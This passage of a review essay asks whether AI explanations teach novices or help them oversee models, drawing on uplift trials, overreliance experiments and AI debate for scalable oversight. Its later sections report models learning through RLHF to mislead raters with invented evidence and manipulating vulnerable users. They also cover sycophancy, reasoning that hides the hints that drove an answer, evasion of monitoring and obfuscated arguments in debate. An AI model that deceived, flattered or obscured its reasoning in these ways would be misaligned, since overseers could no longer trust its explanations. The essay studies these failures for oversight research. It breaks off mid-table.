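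The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without language models. Everyone first had four hours of training in using such models. Participants then worked on five laboratory tasks in 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They had no human teacher and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

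The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had assumed beforehand that 40.4% would succeed with models and 18.8% without. At the observed rates, the trial would have failed to detect a doubling of the odds of success about two times in three.

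Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that a person with models would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have more than doubled a novice's chances or reduced them by about a quarter. People with models also tended to get further through the tasks. For 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked, more people reached the stage with models than without.

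Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching a demonstration may convey tacit knowledge better than reading text. This is plausible for the kind of knowledge that Collins calls somatic, but the ratings don't show that people learned more from videos. Participants with models could also upload photographs to show what they were doing, but 40% of them never did.

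The results suggest that explanations in words can sometimes help with tacit tasks. The researchers had expected one task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but 55.3% of participants without models succeeded at it. The models' benefit was also clearest on this task, with 68.8% of participants who used them succeeding (p = 0.059). On another task, the models often gave wrong technical information, and people who used them were no more likely to finish than people who did not.

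In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) analysed the participants' conversations with the models. The analysis, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Even a clear explanation can't make a novice competent if its content is wrong.

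The trial's models dated from mid-2025, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Novices might therefore do better today, but there does not yet seem to be a published randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models.

### Better work without lasting skill

The benefit to novices is much clearer when the task is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a test that required long written answers, on which people with and without models scored about the same.

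OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* likewise reports that, in a randomised experiment with more than 1,000 students, access to ChatGPT helped them close an expertise gap on a university assignment. OpenAI ran this study of its own product with researchers at Bocconi University.

Gains like these may not show that anyone has learned anything, because a novice can hand in what the model wrote. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested for learning directly in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*. They gave 573 consultants data science tasks outside their skills, and gave some of them access to ChatGPT and training in how to use it. ChatGPT could not solve the tasks by itself. The consultants who had it did better on all three tasks than those who didn't, though not as well as data scientists. But when they later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, there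 was no evidence that they did better than the others.

By the same reasoning, the hospital manager could write a competent report on a retinal photograph with the model's help and still not recognise beading in the next photograph. But the consultants had mainly used ChatGPT to get a task done, and might have learned more from a model that made them practise.

One AI tool lets therapy students practise with simulated patients. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) followed 25 students for five weeks. The students found the practice more useful for learning when they received feedback from the model and also had to reflect on specific things they had said. This agrees with psychologists' findings on practice and feedback, but it is based on the students' opinions of their learning rather than a test of their skill.

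### Judging what a learner will find hard

A teacher has to predict what the learner will find difficult in order to decide what to explain, what to leave out and which example to show first. A model that misjudges this could give the manager a correct explanation that leaves out what she most needs.

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well 21 language models could estimate the difficulty of exam questions for students. They used about 4,200 questions from an American medical licensing exam, an English reading test and both parts of the SAT, an American college admission test. They already knew how hard each question was for real test-takers. They showed each model the questions with their correct answers, asked it to estimate how hard each one was, and compared its ranking with the ranking from real test-takers.

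A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders were identical, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. The average was 0.28 overall and 0.13 on the medical questions. GPT-4.1 did best, with 0.44, while the newer and more capable GPT-5 scored 0.34. The more advanced models also tended to underestimate how hard the questions were for people.

The models' own mistakes are little help in estimating how hard a question is for people, because models make few mistakes on questions that people often get wrong. Of the third of medical questions that people found hardest, 70% were answered correctly by more than nine in ten models. Instructing a model to behave like a weak student made little difference. GPT-5 got 94.6% of the medical questions right without that instruction and 93.9% with it. Li and colleagues call this the curse of knowledge, psychologists' name for the same bias in people.

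The models' difficulty ratings also barely predicted which questions they would get wrong themselves. Given one question that a model answered wrongly and one that it answered correctly, the model had rated the wrongly answered question as harder 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. A learner therefore could not rely on the model to be more cautious about the topics on which it was likely to mislead her.

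Human experts misjudge beginners too, so these results don't show that models are worse teachers than people. The models had no examples of real students' errors and no special training for the task, either of which might have helped. Averaging GPT-5's estimates over several simulated students raised its correlation to 0.47, although Li and colleagues think this only evened out random variation.

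Ranking exam questions for a whole population is also different from teaching one person. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026), which uses Brazil's national secondary school exam, notes that little is known about whether models can adjust their estimates to different groups of students. A wrong guess about what the manager knows will do the most damage in the written explanation attached to an ordinary answer, because the model can't test her as it goes, as it could in a conversation.

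### Why the two trials may have differed

The tutoring and laboratory experiments differed in so many ways that no single cause can explain their results with confidence:

| | Cho and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write replies to pupils' mistakes | Carry out laboratory procedures by hand |
| Duration | One practice question and five replies | 39 four-hour sessions |
| Help from the model | A fixed guide, the same for everyone in a group | Conversations that participants had to steer themselves |
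| Alternative | The experts' account, other guides or examples alone | The internet, including videos |
| Outcome | Scores from 0 to 10, assigned by a model | Success or failure against fixed laboratory standards |

The most obvious difference is that one task was written and the other manual. A novice can follow "begin by acknowledging the effort" as soon as she reads it, but she still has to practise a hand movement after reading a correct description of it. The large gains on computer-based biology tasks also suggest that this difference matters. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the models' wrong advice would have caused trouble even for someone with perfect manual skill.

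The outcome measures probably contributed a great deal. A single friendly phrase can raise a tutoring score, but getting good results in all three laboratory tasks is much harder than in one. Suppose people have a 40% chance of completing each of three tasks, independently of the others. About 6.4% will complete all three, or 5 people out of 77. If a model raised each chance to 45%, about 9.1% would, or 7 people. Nobody could distinguish this improvement from luck in a trial of that size.

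The effect of duration is harder to predict. Eight weeks gave people with models more time to learn from them, but it also gave people without models time to find the same information elsewhere. The tutoring novices who lacked the guide could not have caught up this way during five replies. The guide's advantage might have been smaller if they had been free to look up tips on correcting students.

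The novices' prior knowledge may matter as much as any of this. The adults in the tutoring experiment could already do primary school arithmetic and encourage a child, so they mostly learned from the guide when to use those abilities. The laboratory novices also had to acquire the abilities their task required. The hospital manager is closer to the laboratory novices in this respect, even though her task involves no manual work.

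Neither experiment tested people as overseers. Cho and colleagues never asked their participants to decide which of a model's replies would help a pupil. Someone who has learned that good replies begin with praise might be more likely to approve the useless one about the cookies. Researchers could test this by showing participants a mixture of good replies and friendly but unhelpful ones, and measuring how well they tell the two apart with and without the guide.

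The laboratory participants repeatedly had to decide whether to follow a model's advice, some of which was wrong. But the trial measured completed tasks and stages, which can't show how often people recognised bad advice before acting on it.

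## When an explanation persuades without informing

Some experiments, unlike the laboratory trial, count how often people accept an AI system's wrong answers, a mistake called overreliance. In most of them, one system explains its own answer to one person, who then decides alone, as the hospital manager does.

### Fluency in place of correctness

The manager can't check the words "venous beading" against the photograph, so she has to judge the explanation by qualities such as how fluent and detailed it is and how confident it sounds. These are reasonable clues when the writer is human, since someone who knows nothing about retinas would struggle to write a convincing paragraph about them.

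The value of fluency as a clue depends on how often the model also explains wrong answers fluently. Suppose the model is right about 80% of photographs, and writes a fluent explanation for 95% of its right readings but only 60% of its wrong ones. A reading with a fluent explanation is then right with probability 0.76/(0.76 + 0.12), or about 86%, so the manager has some reason to trust it more. If the model also writes fluently for 95% of its wrong readings, the probability stays at 80%, the same as before she read the explanation. Language models can write fluently about almost anything, so the second case is probably closer to the truth.

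*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested whether good explanations of forecasts are also useful. In four of five tasks, the explanations did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. A control with empty explanations indicated that the mere presence of text made the judges more confident, whatever it contained. In the fifth task, accuracy fell from 30% to 15% when the judges received an explanation. The judges were language models, so people may react differently.

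Models are good at persuading people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), an earlier experiment with almost 77,000 participants, found that the methods that made models more persuasive about politics also tended to make their claims less accurate. Donating and voting are different from checking a medical reading, but an overseer who can't judge the content is exposed to the same persuasive skills.

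### Higher acceptance of right and wrong answers

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) ran one of the best-known experiments on overreliance, *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from an American law school admission test. An AI system about as accurate as the participants helped them. Some saw only its answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation.

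People who had the system's help did better than people or the system alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in fact-checking. They had 80 online workers judge claims using either a search engine or a language model's explanations. The workers were about equally accurate with both, and much faster with the explanations. But they tended to believe the explanations even when they were wrong, a problem that averages over all claims would have hidden.

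More recent results are less uniform. Cohen, Feng and colleagues first published their study in 2026 under a title that began "The Persuasion Paradox". According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), participants caught 16.2% of the model's errors when it explained itself, and 37.5% when it gave only a number for its confidence. In August the researchers released a revision with a more cautious title, in which the differences in error-catching between the four kinds of support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). A gap of 21 points would matter a great deal if it were real, but a larger experiment would have to confirm it.

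The form of the explanation may matter too. In a pilot study, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people followed 62.0% of wrong recommendations without an explanation, 62.5% when they saw which features had influenced the system, and 70.9% when the explanation was a prediction of the outcome. Participants varied widely, with standard deviations of more than 20 points. In every group, people still followed right recommendations more often than wrong ones.

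*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a large experiment that varied how persuasive the explanations were. None of the versions made people meaningfully more or less accurate than seeing the prediction alone. One analysis suggested that people who read the more persuasive versions were worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but it was exploratory, so the result needs another test before anyone relies on it.

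Explanations can also make people reject answers for poor reasons. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which some explanations highlighted words related to gender and others highlighted words relevant to the task. People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the system when they saw the gender-related words highlighted, because they suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate.

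Explanations can influence the people affected by a decision in the same way they influence overseers. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports that explaining how the AI works made people trust an unfavourable ruling more and reduced their intention to appeal. Courts find some of their mistakes through appeals, so this effect is beneficial only if the rulings are right.

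### How expertise changes the effect

Few of these experiments compared people who had the relevant concepts with people who lacked them. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) did so in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 136 people with different levels of skill to identify birds with an AI system's help. Some of the explanations were wrong, even when the system had named the right species. The researchers also varied how assertive the explanations sounded.

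*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), which reviews this research, describes the wrong explanations as logically inconsistent with the picture. If a caption mentions a yellow breast and the bird's breast is white, anyone can see the mistake. But if the caption mentions a "supercilium", a novice can't notice that the bird has none unless she knows that the word means the stripe above the eye. Wrong explanations made people less accurate at identifying birds, and non-experts' accuracy fell the most.

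The same review describes a related experiment in which people classified buildings by architectural style. Wrong explanations led them to make worse decisions while they had the system's help and left them less able to classify buildings on their own afterwards. For an overseer, this is worse than a single bad decision because she carries a false concept into the next case. The experiment also shows that people learn from explanations even when teaching is not the aim.

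In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (2022), Ford and Keane kept the task the same and changed only how familiar the material was. They showed 96 people a system's classifications of handwritten digits, with similar examples as explanations. The digits were either the familiar 0 to 9 or the numerals of Kannada, a language of southern India. Unfamiliar numerals changed how long people took and how correct and helpful they thought the system's output was. Someone new to Kannada doesn't know which differences between two shapes matter, whereas a person who reads 3s every day can see at a glance that a badly written 3 doesn't look like the 8s beside it.

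The medical evidence is similar. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that non-experts diagnosing skin cancer deferred to the AI system even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. DHInsights (2026), apparently describing the same study, reports that primary care physicians and laypeople judged pictures of skin lesions with help that ranged from a bare prediction to a language model's explanation. It adds that the explanations could do more harm than good in some situations.

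Medical training and experience in other fields don't always protect people, though. They help most when the expert can compare the explanation with something she can see.

### Justified overrides in a field experiment

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, report an experiment on real applications to the 2024 health equity challenge run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 community volunteers screened 48 proposals. They used a checklist of objective and subjective criteria to decide whether each proposal was good enough for the next round.

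Screeners worked without AI, saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject the proposal, or saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of these three conditions.

Screeners who saw GPT-4's recommendation, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds, the rationale made no significant difference. When the grounds were subjective, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. A screener could check the application to see whether a team had a working prototype, for example, but couldn't look up whether an idea was original, so a well-written rationale could be enough to persuade them.

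The effect was about the same for experts and volunteers, which seems to conflict with the results on birds and skin lesions. But Lane and colleagues counted people as experts if they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it. These people know how to judge proposals in general, though they may know little about the medical problem a particular proposal addresses.

A later paper on the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions. Screeners made better decisions with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not the recommendations came with rationales. The rationales did not improve decisions further, but they made screeners more likely to follow the recommendations. The paper attributes this partly to the coherence of the text, which screeners seem to have treated as a sign that the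 recommendation was sound.

The 2026 version of the study, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), examines cases where GPT-4 was wrong. It reports that the rationales made people less likely to correctly reject a bad recommendation, which the researchers call a productive override. Screeners were especially likely to follow a recommendation to reject, so they turned down more proposals that an expert panel would have kept. In this version, only recommendations without rationales improved decisions compared with people working alone.

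In Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, screeners who saw GPT-4's recommendation agreed with it about 75% of the time, with or without a rationale. Those who never saw it agreed 54% of the time, so most of the increase in agreement came from the recommendation itself. The rationale mainly changed which recommendations screeners followed, and it made their mistakes more one-sided, as they let through fewer weak proposals and rejected more good ones.

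An organisation that screens for fraud might accept that trade-off, but it is a poor one for early-stage ideas, because a later round can still remove a weak proposal but nobody will look again at a rejected one. Also, no fact settles which proposals were good, so a "wrong" decision here is one that differed from the judgement of four experts, who may have had their own blind spots.

More encouragingly, screeners who clicked more often while looking at a recommendation to reject on objective grounds were more likely to override it, particularly when they were given a rationale. The researchers did not control how much people clicked, so those who already disagreed may have looked harder. Still, the result fits the idea that a rationale is useful to someone who can check it.

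### The verification argument

Fok and Weld, who had both worked on the study by Bansal and colleagues, developed this idea into a general argument in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). It runs roughly as follows:

1. A person and an AI system can do better together than either does alone only if the person accepts the system's right answers and rejects enough of its wrong ones.
2. To do that, she has to find out in each case whether the answer is right.
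3. Most explanations describe what influenced the system or argue for its answer, and neither of these establishes that the answer is right.
4. Explanations therefore help only where they make it cheaper to verify the answer, and for many tasks they don't.

Mazes are a good example of a task where an explanation lets people check the answer. Finding the way out of a large maze can take minutes, but if someone draws the route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it runs through a wall.

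In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues used mazes to test when people check an AI system's suggestions. In five studies with 731 participants, a simulated AI system suggested an exit, sometimes with an explanation. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to follow. They helped less when people could easily solve the maze themselves or when the explanation took a lot of work to follow. People also relied less on wrong answers when being right earned them more money.

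People who ignore explanations are not necessarily lazy. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier reading comprehension experiment in which checking the system's summary and explanation was as hard as reading the passage. Vasconcelos was not surprised that people accepted the answer without checking it.

A simple calculation shows why the manager's case is harder. Suppose the model is wrong with probability q, accepting a wrong answer costs L, and checking costs c and catches a share d of the errors. If we ignore the right answers she might reject by mistake, checking is worth the effort when

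c < q × d × L

Suppose the AI is wrong 20% of the time (q = 0.2), checking takes 5 minutes (c), and a missed error does the equivalent of 100 minutes of damage (L). An ophthalmologist who catches 90% of errors saves 18 minutes on average by checking, which is more than the 5 minutes it takes, so she should check. The manager might catch only 10% and save 2 minutes, so she shouldn't. Higher stakes would eventually make checking worthwhile for her, but she would still miss nine errors in ten. Rewards and warnings affect how hard she tries, but her problem is that she can't recognize most errors (d is close to zero).

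### Verification without the concept

The people in the maze studies already knew what a route and a wall were, and lacked only the answer. The experiments therefore support the claim that people check when checking takes little effort, but they can't show that an explanation makes checking possible for someone who lacks the concept.

An explanation of the retinal photograph could replace the word "beading" with claims the manager understands. Suppose the model marks five points along one vein and gives the width at each. She can check the widths with a measuring tool. If they are correct but all about the same, she has caught an error without being able to recognize beading.

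If the widths do vary, she still has to trust that this much variation counts as beading and that nothing else caused it, such as an artery crossing the vein. An honest explanation would make both assumptions explicit. Otherwise, she might confirm the five measurements, feel that she had verified the reading, and approve it with more confidence than before.

So a person without the concept usually checks part of an answer and defers on the rest. This works well if the model's errors tend to be in the part the person can check, such as the vein measurements, but hardly at all if the model measures veins perfectly and mistakes crossings for beads.

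Fok and Weld also distinguish two ways of judging whether a person's reliance was appropriate. The first is by outcome, so accepting a wrong answer is always a mistake. The second is by whether her strategy was reasonable given what she knew. If the model is right about 95% of patients like this one and the manager is right about 55%, accepting its readings is a good strategy, even for the one that turns out to be wrong. By that standard she may be doing her job as well as anyone could, though she adds nothing to the model's accuracy.

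Critics of the verification argument could object that it considers only one decision at a time. Studying an explanation for longer than the case itself would take is a waste of effort if the manager will never see another photograph, but it may be worth the effort if there are a thousand more to judge. The students who watched butterflies change species spent three minutes on a lesson that didn't help them verify any decision, but they could then classify new butterflies themselves.

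### Explanations that reduced overreliance

Some explanations of images have helped people catch errors. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people caught more of the system's errors with photographs of similar meals than with lists of ingredients. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) goes further by marking which parts of two pictures the system has matched, such as the beaks of two birds, so a novice can compare them even if she knows nothing else about the species.

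Most of the remaining mistakes were between species that look almost the same. When the system called a California gull a western gull, 21 users failed to reject its answer with one kind of explanation, and 15 with another. Comparing parts helps when an untrained eye can see the difference, and these gulls are hard even for birdwatchers to tell apart.

Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that visual annotations also helped clinicians make better decisions, and that the clinicians lost more accuracy by ignoring right advice than by trusting wrong advice. In such cases, an explanation that simply makes people more trusting will do some good. But these clinicians already knew how to read a scan, so an annotation only had to direct their attention.

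The timing and presentation of an explanation can matter as much as its content. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), a later study from the same group as the meal experiment, tested designs that make people think before they accept an answer, for example by showing the system's recommendation only after they have made their own decision. These designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people liked them least. Si and colleagues had the model argue both that a claim was true and that it was false. The fact-checkers then relied less on wrong explanations, but were not significantly more accurate than people using a search engine.

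These designs stop people from accepting an answer without thinking, so they should help an overseer who could have caught the error but didn't try. If the manager has to judge the photograph before she sees the model's reading, she will have made a guess, but she still won't know whether to believe her guess or the model's reading.

People don't always want explanations that would help them. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as lenders with an AI system that predicted which borrowers would default. Participants undervalued explanations even when the explanations complemented what they already knew and made their decisions more accurate. When their bonus depended on repayment, they also avoided explanations that might have revealed discrimination against women or non-white borrowers. A developer who makes a good explanation optional can't assume that overseers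 will open it.

### Training on human approval

In the cases so far, the model has been persuasive by accident. But training on human approval can also reward a model for explanations that only seem right, if raters can't tell them from correct ones.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses a reward model in place of human raters. The researchers trained models on questions about long stories and on programming problems, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was right.

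After the training, people approved more answers, but the models were not right more often. The share of wrong answers people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% for the stories and from 29.6% to 47.9% for the programs. The models had learned to support wrong answers by inventing evidence or selecting it from the story. Some of their faulty programs passed the simple tests people tried, and were harder to read.

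The evaluators lacked time more than concepts, since most people could judge an answer about a story if they had read the whole story. Unlimited time, by contrast, would not improve the manager's position.

A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong cast doubt on this result. Researchers who reviewed the experiment's code reported serious bugs that made the training unrealistic and made it unusually easy for the model to earn reward without doing the task. When they corrected one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. The 2024 figures are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary training misleads people.

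The concern has support beyond that one study. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest, so the average approval score would hardly have changed. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later wrote that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that kept this behaviour in check.

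Training can also make answers easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a model to solve school mathematics problems so that a much smaller model could verify its solutions. As the training went on, people with little time became more accurate at judging these solutions. But the researchers also trained a "sneaky" version to write wrong solutions that would fool the small model, and people became worse at judging those. Nearly every adult has the concepts used in school mathematics, so it would take another experiment to find out whether the method helps people who lack the concepts they need.

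### True concepts that the model did not use

An explanation can also mislead when every statement in it is true. The manager may learn to recognize beading from the model's explanation even if the model has really been responding to the date that one old camera prints. Her only mistake would then be about what the model responds to.

A model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one of the options. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. In the remaining cases, the reasoning gave other grounds for the answer. Explanations that omitted the hint also tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so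 a reader who takes length as a sign of care would tend to trust the wrong ones.

Those models are old, but newer ones still have the problem, as OpenAI found when it tested whether GPT-6 Astra could evade monitoring. The rationales in the MIT Solve experiment had a simpler limitation. Lane and colleagues point out that GPT-4 generated them the same way it generated its recommendations, as text, so they were plausible justifications and did not reveal its internal workings.

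This matters less for teaching, because beading is a real sign of disease regardless of how the model reached its reading. However, overseers could have learned that equally well from a textbook.

The explanation misleads the manager about when the model will fail. The model will fail when the hospital replaces the old camera, but she will expect it to struggle with photographs in which the veins are blurred and to do well when they are sharp. Her new skill will help her only if she looks at each photograph herself before reading what the model wrote.

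## Judging an answer without learning its concepts

Suppose a second model classifies the same retina as healthy. The hospital manager still can't recognise venous beading, but she knows that at least one of the models is wrong, and she can compare how each supports its answer. Some proposals for scalable oversight would use such disagreements to let the overseer pick the right answer without learning the concept behind it.

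### Choosing between two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson should decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. An older version of the question appears in Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman assumes that the layperson cannot become an expert before she has to decide. Scientists assess a colleague by comparing his claims with their own opinions, but the layperson can't do this because she has no opinions on the subject that she trusts.

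The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman compares the layperson to a juror who hears two witnesses contradict each other about a crime. The juror did not see the crime, but she can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy, 2024) lists five kinds of evidence Goldman proposed for judging experts: how well each expert answers the other's arguments, whether other experts agree, how qualified assessors rate them, what interests and biases they have, and how often they have been right.

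Levy accepts that people often gain knowledge from this evidence, but he doubts that it can help someone who has no idea whom to trust. A practised speaker for an industry will probably out-argue a genuine expert who rarely debates. Agreement among experts is better evidence, but only to the extent that they reached their views independently. Scientists constantly rely on each other, and it takes knowledge of the field to tell whether they do so too much. Levy concludes that people can use Goldman's criteria to extend their existing trust to new sources, but that the criteria won't help someone who starts out trusting the wrong people.

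Goldman also warned laypeople against simply counting the experts on each side. In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that counting is often a bad idea but argues that the independence principle behind this warning is not true in general. An expert who partly depends on another may still add evidence. Suppose the manager gives the first expert's reading a 50% chance of being right. Agreement from a colleague who always agrees with that expert leaves it at 50%. If the colleague agrees with 95% of the expert's right readings and 70% of the wrong ones, his agreement raises the probability to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.70), or about 58%. An independent expert who would agree with 90% of the right readings and 20% of the wrong ones raises it to 82%.

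### When the experts are AI systems

Skill in argument is an even poorer guide to which answer is right when the experts are AI systems, because a developer can instruct a language model to defend either answer.

Overseers can also easily give too much weight to agreement among models. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and models from different companies have learned from much of the same text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instructed some members of language model panels to start from a false belief, then had the panels discuss factual disputes. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy was 50.9% before the discussion and 48.1% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In panels of seven that mixed several models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The members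 of the mixed panels also had different invented backgrounds, so the variety of models may not fully explain the gain.

Test scores and independent audits can serve as a model's credentials. The manager has to trust whoever ran the test, but if she already trusts the regulator, she can extend that trust to models it has approved. Interests are harder to assess. The company wants to sell its model, and training on human approval may have rewarded the model for sounding right. But developers have some control over what a model is rewarded for, and they can, for example, reward it for exposing another model's mistakes.

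A track record is probably the most useful evidence, and it is easier to obtain for a model than for a person. The hospital could run both models on 1,000 old photographs whose diagnoses specialists have since settled, and should then look at the cases where the models disagreed. Suppose one model is right about 90% of retinas and the other about 85%, their mistakes are independent, and each retina is either severely damaged or not. The better model is right and the other wrong in 13.5% of cases, and the reverse happens in 8.5%. So when they disagree, the better model is right only about 61% of the time.

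But the record only helps if the new photographs resemble the old ones and the company hasn't changed the model since.

### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate between AI systems in *AI safety via debate* (2018). A typical debate has four steps:

1. Two equally capable systems each defend a different answer to the same question.
2. They argue for a fixed number of rounds, and each can respond to the other's arguments.
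3. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which answer is right.
4. If developers are using the debate for training, they reward the system that won.

Levy notes that choosing between two answers may take less expertise than working one out. The judge can build on whatever both experts accept and let them identify the points that matter most. Debate also gives each system a reason to look for the weakest claim in the other's argument.

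In the hospital, one system might argue that the retina shows beading in two quarters. Its opponent accepts this for one quarter, but argues that the narrow places in the other are only points where an artery crosses the vein. The manager then has to decide whether a vessel crosses the vein at three marked points. She may be able to see this herself, although she would never have thought to check. She can provisionally accept the claims the opponent did not dispute, because it would have gained by refuting them.

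Debate could also shorten the judge's work. If each exchange halves the disputed part of an argument, ten exchanges reduce an argument of 1,024 steps to a single step. All of this assumes that refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly.

### When the judge cannot settle the last claim

The judge has to understand the final claim in dispute. Suppose both systems agree that nothing crosses the vein and that its width varies by 12%, but one calls this beading and the other calls it normal. The manager still has to make the judgement she couldn't make before the debate. Further rounds will help only if the systems can break that judgement down into something she can see or look up.

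A dishonest debater may also win by making an argument too complicated for its opponent to refute. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. Suppose a debater defends a wrong answer with 100 steps, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The honest opponent knows the conclusion is wrong, but a step it challenges at random has only a 1% chance of being the false one, and it has to admit that any particular step the judge asks about is probably right. The judge can't reject the argument just because the opponent insists there is a mistake somewhere, since a dishonest opponent could raise the same objection to a sound argument.

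Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded with *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (2025). In their version, a system called the prover breaks its argument into steps, and a second system, the estimator, gives the probability that each step is right. The prover must then choose one of these probabilities, argue that it is too high or too low, and break that step down further. The estimator no longer has to find the false step. It could give each of the 100 steps a probability of 99%, and a prover that doesn't know where the mistake is would struggle to show which estimate is wrong.

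The proof that honesty can win such a debate assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. A chain of 100 independent steps isn't stable. If each step is 99.9% likely to be right, the whole chain is about 90% likely to be right, but at 99% per step this falls to about 37%. An argument from several separate lines of evidence would be more stable. However, the proof is about how much computation the systems need, so it doesn't show that a human judge would understand the step on which the systems disagree.

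### Early experiments with hidden texts

The first encouraging results came from reading comprehension. *Debate helps supervise unreliable experts* (Michael et al., 2023) found that when debaters had a text that the judges could not read, judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for a single assigned answer. *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a consultant was more capable, because the judges agreed with it more often. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) used weaker language models as judges on a wider range of tasks, and found that without a hidden text, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

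The hidden text matters because the debaters could support their claims by quoting it, and the judge knew the quotations were genuine. A quotation saying that a character left the house at noon gives the judge a fact she lacked, in terms she already understands. The manager, by contrast, can see the whole photograph but lacks the concept she needs to interpret it.

### Debates about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) tested debate on a subject about which people already had strong opinions. The judges were 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who assessed claims such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds, and the judge could ask questions. In consultancy,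 a single copy argued for one verdict, which was correct about half the time.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Difference in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% | 10.1 points |
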